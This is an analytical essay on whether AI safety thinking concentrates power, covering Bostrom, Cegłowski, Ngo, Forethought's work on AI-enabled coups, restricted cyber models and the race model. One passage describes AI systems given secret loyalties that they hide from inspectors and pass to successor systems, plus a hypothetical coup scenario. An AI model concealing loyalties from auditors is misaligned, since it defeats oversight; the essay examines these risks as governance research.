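Cegłowski made an early version of this argument in his Zagreb talk, which was mainly about distraction. On Idle Words, under the heading "Megalomania", he complains that people who expect a machine to take over the world use that expectation to justify intelligent people taking over first, to fix the world before AI breaks it. He quotes Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who had told President Obama that many of the young men building AI hoped it would spare them the mess of politics and society. In Cegłowski's view, these people have noticed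 that the world is not a programming problem and want to turn it into one by designing a god-like machine.

The reasoning he describes is dangerous because anyone can use it. A programmer who believes that somebody will soon rule the world, and who trusts himself more than his rivals, has a reason to hurry, and his rivals can reason the same way about him.

Cegłowski thinks "AI cosplay" does even more social harm. Bostrom had listed six skills a machine would need to take over the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Cegłowski says people in Silicon Valley who fear such a machine seem to use the list as a plan for themselves. His favourite example is Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. He says Altman had teams working on how to reinvent cities and was secretly trying to swing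 that year's presidential election. He has also seen self-described rationalists call people they consider ineffective "non-player characters", the term for video game characters that no human controls. He compares the believers to children in a tent who shine torches on the walls and are frightened by their own shadows.

Cegłowski singled out Altman, who went on to lead OpenAI and have a great deal of power over AI. That doesn't show that fear of AI made Altman ambitious. Apart from hacking, the skills on Bostrom's list would suit almost any founder of a technology company, whether or not the founder had heard of Bostrom.

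Matthew Gray answered both complaints for MIRI. He replied to the charge of megalomania that it would be very bad if developers were overconfident about the tasks they gave the first machines smarter than people. He recommended modest tasks with a definite end, because they are easier to get right and do less damage if they go wrong. This is sensible advice about accidents, but it doesn't address who sets the tasks. Someone can still use a modest task to overthrow a government. A general attempting a coup could tell a machine, "Keep the army's radios silent until six tomorrow morning." That task has a definite end, and the machine could carry it out perfectly.

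Cegłowski also mocks an industry full of rich men who think they are Batman. Gray replies that it matters whether people develop AI responsibly, not who gets the credit. However, the objection to such men is that nobody elected them, and modesty would not make them more accountable.

On cosplay, Gray agrees that treating people as pawns is wrong, but he doubts that people interested in alignment do it more than other programmers, engineers or mathematicians. Neither man offers figures. Gray adds that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on whether they admired Leo Szilard's temperament. He is right that a researcher's character is poor evidence of the size of a danger, though it is more relevant to whether that researcher should control the dangerous technology.

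MIRI once had roughly the ambition that Cegłowski describes. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky explained that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI then called itself, existed to build a friendly AI because someone had to do it, and "'Someone' is us." He later gave up that plan and now campaigns for a halt. Even if its motives were good, a small group that built a friendly superintelligence for everyone's benefit would have made that decision for everyone.

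### A promise to share

An example helps test the claim that nothing binds the winner. Suppose the paperclip company builds a superintelligence that does exactly what its owner tells it. Some years earlier, the company published a promise to share the benefits.

Bostrom suggests making such a promise through what he calls a windfall clause. Shareholders would keep profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and anything above it would go to all of humanity in equal shares. He points out that a company gives up almost nothing by adopting the clause, since it is very unlikely ever to earn that much.

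In its first year with the machine, the company earns three trillion dollars. Under its promise, it owes two trillion of that to about 8.2 billion people, or roughly $244 each. The owner could avoid paying by spending the money on new factories, so that less of it counts as profit, or by moving the machine to another company that never made the promise. If anyone sued, he could use the machine to write his defence.

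At this stage a determined government could still stop him by changing the law, sending in tax inspectors or cutting off his electricity. If the machine then gives him a decisive strategic advantage, the inspectors can't make him do anything, including pay the $244. Any constraint on him has to take effect before the machine is strong enough to protect him from a court.

If he kept his word, everyone would be $244 richer each year. But he promised to share only the money, so he alone would still decide which candidates the machine helped elect and which of his competitors it ruined.

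### Who would enforce the books' safeguards

Bostrom hopes that his common good principle will begin as a voluntary commitment by researchers and companies and that governments will later write it into laws and treaties, which states would enforce. But if a state nationalised the winning project, as he expects, it would have to enforce the principle against itself. The further ahead that state was, the less other governments could do if it failed to.

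*Superintelligence* also discusses coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence should aim at. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act wherever those wishes agree. Cegłowski tells his audience, "Now go write the code," after quoting Yudkowsky's definition.

If somebody did write this goal, the machine would need no outside enforcer, because it wouldn't take orders from its owner. Yudkowsky also hoped that people would have less reason to fight over who built the machine if every builder gave it the same goal. This works only if they can check which goal it was given. The owner of the paperclip company could announce that his machine served humanity's extrapolated wishes when it really served his. Protests would prove little either way, since such a machine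 is supposed to follow what people would want on reflection, even if they now demand something else.

Russell's machine has a similar weakness when someone chooses its design. The manufacturer has to choose it over an obedient machine, which many customers would prefer. Regulators could require it through the approval scheme that Russell wants for software, but such a rule is harder to enforce against a machine that the paperclip company uses only in its own buildings than against a product that thousands of customers can inspect.

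Ord's Long Reflection has no obvious enforcer either. For as long as it lasted, perhaps centuries, any government or company with a superintelligence would have to refrain from settling humanity's future in its own favour. A body strong enough to make every government wait would be an especially tempting target for anyone who wanted to rule.

*How to Make the Future Better*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. An expiry date helps citizens see clearly whether their rulers are keeping the agreement. But it doesn't force anyone to leave office, and a ruler with an army of obedient machines could extend the date.

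### Surveillance in a vulnerable world

Five years after *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considered a remedy that would concentrate control far more than a windfall clause would. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

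Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could ban physics research and confiscate glass and batteries, but students would still work out the method and people would hide some of the materials. Even in the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the police execute people on the spot for owning banned materials.

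The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

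AI is only one of Bostrom's possible black balls. In a note he mentions the race to superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe machine and losing to someone more reckless. But the remedies he examines apply to any black ball, and critics of AI warnings have cited them as a sign of where such thinking leads.

Bostrom considers extremely effective preventive policing for dangers that any individual could unleash. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send continuous recordings to a computer. When software detects suspicious activity, an officer looks at the recording and may question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom estimates that if monitoring cost about $140 a person each year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Software and other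 people would watch the officers to prevent abuse.

He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. One in a million was about 7,700 people in 2019. He adds that after the ruin of a few great cities the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. For 7,700 plotters, that would be 770,000 innocent prisoners.

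One country's police could not protect the world if another country refused to monitor its citizens. Bostrom likens a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He therefore also wants an institution that can make states cooperate when civilisation is at stake. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, he writes, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everybody else in an emergency. Critics of concentration fear something very close to this, although Bostrom is describing what would be enough to prevent devastation, not what he would like.

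He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that fell to a harmful ideology might never allow another political experiment. Building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it on standby would, in his view, create a tool for "turnkey totalitarianism". As a partial safeguard, he suggests "structured transparency", in which the system runs only if several independent parties agree and each official sees only the information she needs. He concludes that the hypothesis is one reason in favour of more surveillance and stronger global governance, but adds, "This paper offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments."

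Journalists were less careful. Bostrom presented the idea in a TED talk in April 2019, before the final version of the paper appeared. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, that he had argued for mass surveillance. Bostrom told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and that both surveillance and global governance carried massive risks.

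Some critics also overstated Bostrom's position. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* called his plan a one-size-fits-all antidote. When a reader objected, the essay's author admitted to having been a little sloppy and agreed that Bostrom had given one consideration in favour of the plan, not a final verdict. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* challenges Bostrom's premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing. The first objection has limited force against Bostrom's imagined glass-and-battery bomb, since a few thousand people who wanted a catastrophe could be enough. The second is more promising, because a world that could stop one dangerous line of research might not need to watch everybody. Bostrom anticipated this objection, arguing that holding back a technology may buy time but won't solve a lasting vulnerability.

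Critics can also object that the paper describes the proposed system in more detail than its risks. Bostrom says he will write almost nothing about the drawbacks because people already know them well, which is a reasonable way to divide up the work among scholars. But he estimates the cost of the cameras per person and describes the officers' duties, while leaving for "further exploration" how likely it is that anybody could keep the system out of the wrong hands. Structured transparency would also be weakest in the case he calls satisfactory, because a dominant superpower could choose the independent parties.

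Torres, who later became one of the books' fiercest critics, recommended a still greater concentration of power. In *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (2019), Torres argues that new technologies are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented means of attack. Some scholars wanted states to respond with large-scale surveillance, but Torres thinks this is a poor answer because the same technologies weaken a state's ability to enforce its laws. Torres concludes that the only escape that now seems plausible is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence.

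Torres was entitled to change views, and later co-wrote the paper on the TESCREAL ideologies, but the chapter still shows how worry about small groups with terrible weapons can lead someone, step by step, towards supporting a single power over everyone. Giving that power to a machine avoids a human dictator only if the people who build the machine don't keep a way to command it.

### The charge from inside the field

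By 2024, people who worked on AI safety were raising the subject themselves. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, favours job and grant applicants who share its worries, and tries to keep some research and models from being released.

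Ngo accepts that getting anything done takes some power. But he thinks this community seeks more of it than most advocacy groups do, because it judges actions by their results, feels great urgency and focuses on elites. Gray guessed in 2017 that people interested in alignment were not unusual in this respect, but he was comparing them with other programmers. They might be no more manipulative than those programmers and still belong to a movement that gathers more power than an advocacy group such as Greenpeace.

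Ngo also notes that advocates of AI safety helped found three of the leading companies that aim to build AGI. This supports Cegłowski's complaint about megalomania better than his story about Altman and the cities does. Some people who feared what others might do with very powerful AI went on to help build it first. Their companies might still be safer than the ones that would otherwise have led, as the founders would presumably say.

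Ngo writes that outsiders can't easily tell a good motive from a selfish one, so they judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. He expects them to resist, and counts the open-source AI movement as one form this resistance has taken. He recommends informing the public and creating ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also warns people against seeing it as their own job to "ensure" that AI goes well, since others might spoil any such plan and the planner will be tempted to control them.

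Ngo wrote the post in a personal capacity while working at OpenAI. He briefly acknowledges that AGI companies seek power too, but says he left them aside because the public already knows this. The post is therefore more useful for deciding what campaigners should do than for judging who has the most power. A later reviewer on the same page accepts its factual claims but thinks its advice is nearly useless, because American politics will polarise over AI however cooperative the campaigners are.

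Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two co-authors, considers how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. It concentrates on company executives, heads of state and military officials. Two of the three authors did most of the research while working for Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, so the criticism comes from near the centre of the field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, among the great challenges, alongside takeover by a machine.

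Forethought fears that a leader could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of a company could also give AI systems a secret loyalty, which they would hide from inspectors and pass on to the systems they helped build. A few people could also keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

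One imagined scenario shows how these dangers combine. In 2030 the American government puts its most advanced AI development into a single project called Prometheus, coincidentally also the name of the machine in Tegmark's story. The project's director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology and, as Cegłowski would have predicted, tries to prevent this by having the systems build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system. The army buys drones and tanks that run on these later systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

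Forethought thinks coups are a risk whether or not engineers solve alignment. A leader can align AI with himself if they succeed, and if they fail without noticing, he may start a coup with AI that later takes power from him. One participant in the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, the post announcing the research, argued that a plotter would make an AI takeover easier, since he would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't readily use people to keep it in check. People who worry mainly about AI takeover therefore also have reason to worry about plotters.

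The remedies include outside audits for hidden loyalties, rules that make AI systems refuse to help with a coup, and government contracts with several suppliers of military AI. Forethought also wants more than one group to have access to dangerous capabilities, though how widely access should spread depends on the capability.

| Capability | Who should have access or oversight | Danger this is meant to reduce |
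|---|---|---|
| Military research | Several government bodies oversee it, without wide sharing | A small group secretly builds an army |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First those who secure critical systems, then others | One group hacks the armed forces' machines |
| AI research | Employees and auditors | Leaders add loyalties that nobody else can detect |
| Political and military strategy | The public where possible; otherwise staff, auditors, all parties and foreign governments | One leader can outplan everybody else |

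Forethought's conclusion about having few projects differs from that of the race model. It grants that a single national project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and guard its secrets better. But no outsider would know enough to check the project's AI systems, no competitor would have similar systems to set against them, and a secret loyalty could affect every system the army used. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. Which danger is greater depends partly on how close the competitors are and on whether inspectors can detect a secret loyalty, which no one has yet had to look for in a superintelligence.

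Forethought admits that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these protections. It hopes that some will survive, because a customer such as a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself, and that many leaders would take power only if it were easy. It also argues that if people didn't know who would be in a position to seize power, even the most powerful would want protection from a coup. This is true, but the head of a leading AI company knows that he is one of the few people who might get the chance. The owner of the paperclip company, for example, would have been much more willing to sign an agreement to protect against coups before his machine worked.

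### Restricted models and the White House accord

In 2026 companies began to hold back AI systems that were too good at hacking. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post from that year on a forum for effective altruists, examines Anthropic's decision not to release its model Claude Mythos to the public. The model could find and exploit software weaknesses by itself, and the British government's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic gave access to its own staff, a few customers and then the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The partners were to use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

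This is close to what Forethought recommended a year earlier for cyber capabilities. The post's author calls it a useful precedent, because a country's computer systems would be better defended against a small group that wanted to disrupt the country at a decisive moment. But Anthropic alone chose the partners. A hospital or small country that it left out had no agreed procedure for asking to join and nobody to appeal to. The author predicts that states will come to see access to such models as a matter of sovereignty, and that plotters may try to infiltrate or pressure whichever company controls them.

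OpenAI made a similar decision in September, when it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full version of those capabilities. At least two companies now held such models, and competitors usually catch up quickly, so neither had anything like a decisive strategic advantage. The restrictions therefore support the claim that safety measures concentrate access, but not the claim that one holder can dominate the rest. General release would have removed the companies' power to choose who got access, but it would also have given criminals the same tools.

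The closest thing these companies have to a common rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead what he calls a Super Intelligence Force.

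Forethought asks for an external auditor, among other protections, and a board committee might make it harder for a chief executive to act alone. The choice of overseer is weaker, because an overseer appointed by the president is better placed to restrain the companies than to restrain the president. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI, and wants legislators from all the main parties to have access to the information.

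If the paperclip company had signed the accord, its auditor might have discovered that the owner was preparing to break his promise while a court could still have stopped him, but the accord itself would not have required him to keep the promise.

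## The dispute over spreading AI widely

The owner of the paperclip company can be held to a promise only while somebody else is strong enough to enforce it. One way to ensure this is to prevent him from having the only AI of its kind. This is the critics' main alternative to leaving AI development to a few careful projects, and some people who shared Bostrom's fears have supported it too. The main objection is that if everyone can get such an AI, the most careless person who wants one can get it too.

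### Goertzel and the founders of OpenAI

Ben Goertzel leads OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Late in 2015 he reviewed Bostrom's book in an essay, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*. He agrees with Bostrom that progress can come in sudden jumps and that a superintelligence might differ from people as much as people differ from mice. But he thinks Bostrom shows only that extinction is possible, then writes as if it were likely. He argues that the first superintelligences won't be a random pick from all possible minds, because people will build and teach them.

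Goertzel objects to what he calls "Friendly AI vanguardism", the idea that only a small, exceptionally rational group can be trusted to develop AI. He finds it in Yudkowsky's writing, and more faintly in Bostrom's passage about isolated researchers and a lone scientist sponsored by the United Nations. He treats the lone scientist as part of a plan, though Bostrom meant this only as an extreme example. Goertzel also quotes Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer, who calls restricting the work to a chosen few "the highway to tyranny". Tsegaye asks who will control the few, which is a good question no matter how many people sponsor the scientist, and answers that it will be whoever has guns and money.

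Goertzel thinks open development would draw on the whole world's technical and moral insight. He thinks it would also make several AGIs more likely to appear in different places and have to coordinate, which he guesses would prevent disaster better than a single project. He admits that a dictator or a terrorist group could copy the code, but expects them to make slower progress than the world's programmers. This expectation is plausible if the copied code needs years of skilled work, but much less so if it works as soon as somebody downloads it.

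Goertzel sometimes accepts central control. He has suggested that an early AGI could act as a "nanny" that protects humanity from other dangerous technologies, and he concedes that this would be a kind of police state, though a compassionate one. Tsegaye could ask who would control such an AGI.

In December 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and explained their reasons to the journalist Steven Levy. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes the interview at length. Musk said having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, and didn't want one entity to become a million times more powerful than any human. He added that OpenAI, unlike Google, had no shareholders to enrich.

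Levy asked whether spreading AI widely would help Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and he expected many AIs to do the same. He thought it would be much worse if Dr. Evil got a single dominant AI and nobody could counter it.

His answer holds only if defence is about as easy as attack. Honest neighbours can catch a burglar, but if everyone on the street owned one of Bostrom's imagined glass-and-battery bombs, they couldn't undo an explosion. Altman also said that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the results, so the paperclip company could download everything, improve it on its own computers and keep the improvements to itself.

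MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes a statement on OpenAI's website that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on Slate Star Codex lacks the word "safely", the point on which the two sides disagreed.

### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander published his answer within a week of the announcement. He imagines that in 1920 a group of wealthy, educated people fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anybody can make from the engine of a Model T Ford, but a small mistake in building it will destroy half the world. They send instructions to every household, and within a week the whole world is destroyed.

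Alexander thinks the person to worry about is a careless developer rather than a malicious one like Dr. Evil. He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who moves faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a large lead. If he publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it while Dr. Good is still testing.

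Alexander says openly that the argument depends on AI being hard to control and on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI as clever as a cow takes only a month to prove one of the great unsolved theorems and start building a ring around the sun. Nobody would then have time to use one AI to restrain another. He grants that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, the main worry is who controls it, and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense.

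He is less persuasive about concentrated power. He points out that Microsoft once looked unstoppable and then lost ground to Apple and Google, and that software costs almost nothing to copy. He expects a government to act against any company that becomes even a quarter as powerful as itself, unless a hard takeoff makes the company too strong before anybody notices. His argument covers a company that threatens a government, but not a government that takes over the company, as Bostrom expects, or a president who uses its machines against the legislature.

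Alexander also says that a world run by Google "doesn't even weigh on the same scale" as the likely destruction of humanity. That might be true if Google's rule were mild or temporary. But Ord counts a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow as an existential catastrophe, so for him the worst form of Google's rule would belong on the same scale.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had campaigned for open AI, replied in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that the first human-level AI will need computing on a large scale (Hibbard, 2016). If he is right, a download will not be enough for Dr. Amoral or a careless amateur to run such an AI. But the computing requirement will also keep it from most of the people whom openness was meant to empower.

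### A race between two teams or five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modeled Dr. Good's difficulty mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be very powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A higher µ makes skill matter more compared with cutting corners. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

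Only the winner's safety level, *s*, affects what happens next. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity and µ are both 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Both teams start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and since winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because it wins about half the time and its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster when it does. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its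 rival does the same. They stop at 0.5, where the gain from a further cut would equal the loss, and the chance of disaster is then 50 per cent.

With five teams, cutting safety by 0.01 improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount, but the team wins only a fifth of the time, so its expected loss from the cut is just 0.002. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. In general, *s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if that formula gives more than 1. The table applies the formula to other cases.

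| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Safety level (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |

In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own capability, or everybody's. Adding teams usually raises the chance too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, for example, the chance of disaster is about 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

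The model has no variable for openness. Publishing code would probably let more teams compete and bring their capabilities closer together, which is like lowering µ, and both changes generally increase the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, and in the table, halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger. Nobody can use the model to decide whether Dr. Good should publish without estimating which effect is larger.

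### A winner whose machine works

The model also leaves out the danger that critics of concentration fear most. If the paperclip company wins with a safety level of 1 and its owner then uses his obedient machine to rule everyone else, the model counts this as a success. His rivals' dislike of the result affects only how much they skimp on safety during the race, and the model doesn't include people outside the teams.

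A single team has nobody to race and so no reason to cut corners, but it might abuse its power. For a rough comparison, suppose that a rival would prevent any abuse, and that abuse would be as bad as an accident. If enmity and µ are both 1, two teams have a 50 per cent chance of an accident, so having a rival is better only if a single team would be more than 50 per cent likely to abuse its power. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams would have no accidents, so having a rival would be better if there were any chance that a single team would abuse its power.

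In the model, only one team can win and the others finish with nothing, so it is generous to assume that a rival would prevent abuse. Goertzel, Musk and Altman hoped that several working AIs would keep one another in check. Whether that could happen depends mostly on how far ahead the winner is, so the model assumes an answer to one of the main questions in dispute.

### Bostrom on openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) comes closest to an author's reply to people who want AI in many hands. The journal *Global Policy* published a version in February 2017. Bostrom mentions OpenAI and quotes Musk's argument that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have an AI superpower. He names two paramount problems, the control problem and what he calls the political problem, which is how to get the people and institutions that AI makes powerful to use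 it for the common good.

He favours almost any kind of openness in the short run, because free code spreads useful techniques at little cost. He acknowledges that AI could help oppressive regimes target dissidents, but says it could also bring benefits, such as surveillance that reduces crime, and he thinks the good effects are at least as plausible as the bad. He wants policymakers to monitor the dangers, though in some countries policymakers themselves order the surveillance.

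He concedes to the critics that, in the long run, openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and more likely that many people's preferences will influence the future. But it also makes the race closer. Close competitors may overtake a leading team if it needs six more months to make its machine safe, or if a safe machine runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

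Bostrom concludes that, for someone trying to minimise existential risk, a closer race is probably bad for the political problem as well as the control problem. With many independent powers, the world might be unable to stop one of them from releasing a weapon that nobody could defend against. He adds in a note that people who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to favour a close race, because future wealth could be so large that getting some share of it would matter far more to a person than getting a larger share. His disagreement with the critics is therefore partly about how much future generations count.

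Openness might even help a small group to win. Suppose an AI requires three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding each within some period. His chance of finding all three is one in a thousand. In Bostrom's simple model, ten researchers working together have a 65 per cent chance of finding each idea and about a 28 per cent chance of finding all three. If other people publish two of the ideas, the group's chance of completing the set rises to 65 per cent, but the lone researcher's rises a hundredfold, to 10 per cent.

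Bostrom also doubts that having many AIs would keep people safe. Laboratories that copy the same code may copy the same flaw, and competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that lived alongside them. He can imagine AIs competing for customers as companies do, but thinks this might not last without a state strong enough to enforce the law. Those who want many AIs have to explain what would keep that state from becoming the dominant power they wanted to avoid.

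He recommends openness about safety methods and about a project's goals and governance, which helps outsiders find mistakes and gives rivals less reason to race. Some people working on AI safety were more worried about power. Krakovna (2016) reports in *Clopen AI* that people in the field disagree, and she calls the fear of concentrating power over AGI justified.

### Shares instead of code

Bostrom returns to the political problem in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He proposes that companies develop AGI and that investors worldwide be able to buy shares in them. Governments would set rules for responsible development, stronger corporate governance would restrain managers, and legal protections would make it harder for a state to seize foreigners' shares. He calls the model imperfect but thinks it is more practical than an international laboratory, especially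 if AGI arrives soon.

The proposal spreads profits and some votes without spreading the code, so it avoids giving Dr. Amoral the AI. If the paperclip company paid out its three trillion dollars to shareholders, a pension fund with a thousandth of the shares would get three billion. But families without savings would get nothing unless a government or charity invested for them. And if the owner gained a decisive strategic advantage, he could ignore the shareholders' votes as easily as he could break his earlier promise.

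### OpenAI becomes less open

In his paper on openness, Bostrom warned that a laboratory could start open and close later, so early openness was not a credible commitment to share advanced AI. OpenAI's founders were already considering such a change. In a January 2016 email quoted by Willison (2024), co-founder Ilya Sutskever conceded that in Alexander's hard takeoff scenario, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, he thought, sharing would help with recruitment.

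This differs a good deal from what Altman had told Levy a few weeks earlier. People who are promised a benefit must wait for OpenAI to decide what it is, instead of having the code and deciding for themselves what to do with it.

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses, but released the model that November. The company left GPT-4's size and training method out of its 2023 report on the model, citing both competition and safety. In August 2025 it again released models that anyone could download, but kept its strongest ones private. Both caution and business gave OpenAI reasons for secrecy, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each mattered.

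Alexander had feared that OpenAI would give everything away, but it didn't. The prediction in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* fits later events better. It argued that OpenAI had become a credible competitor to Google's DeepMind and made DeepMind more dangerous by giving it somebody to race. OpenAI remained a competitor even after it closed its research and gave up much of the wide access that was supposed to justify adding one.

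### Who can afford an open model

Other companies still release models with open weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

A four-month gap is short enough to make Bostrom's worry about pausing realistic. If the leading company stopped for the six months in his example, the best free models could be two months ahead when it resumed, provided their makers kept up their pace without a leader to learn from. The short gap should also ease fears of a monopoly in a slow takeoff, because the leader would never be far ahead. In Alexander's hard takeoff, however, a machine with cow-like intelligence would become unstoppable within a month, well inside the four-month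 gap.

The gap in what the models can do doesn't show how many people can afford to run them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model doesn't fit on one server. People can rent time on somebody else's computers for much less than the price of two servers, but the owner can cut them off.

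Suppose the paperclip company owns 80,000 such chips, and its neighbours save up for two servers with 16 chips in total. Both download the same model, but the company can run 5,000 copies and the neighbours only one. If the model can do legal work, the company can have thousands of cases prepared at once, and the neighbours must choose which to answer.

Bostrom expected something like this in 2016. He wrote that if everybody had the same algorithms, computing power would matter more, and influence over the future would follow existing wealth and political power more closely. He thought some people might prefer this to rule by whichever laboratory happened to make a breakthrough. Tsegaye presumably wouldn't, since his complaint was about people with guns and money. Open weights reduce the power of a company whose only advantage is secrecy, but not of one like Google, which also owns huge numbers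 of chips.

Open models are more useful to people who don't need many copies. A hospital that Anthropic left out when it restricted access to Claude Mythos could use an open model a few months later to look for weaknesses in its own software, and nobody could revoke its access. Criminals would get the model on the same day, so the hospital would have to fix the weaknesses before the criminals found them. One copy might be enough for that, because the hospital has only its own systems to check. One copy would help a small country much less if it faced a government or company that could run 5,000.
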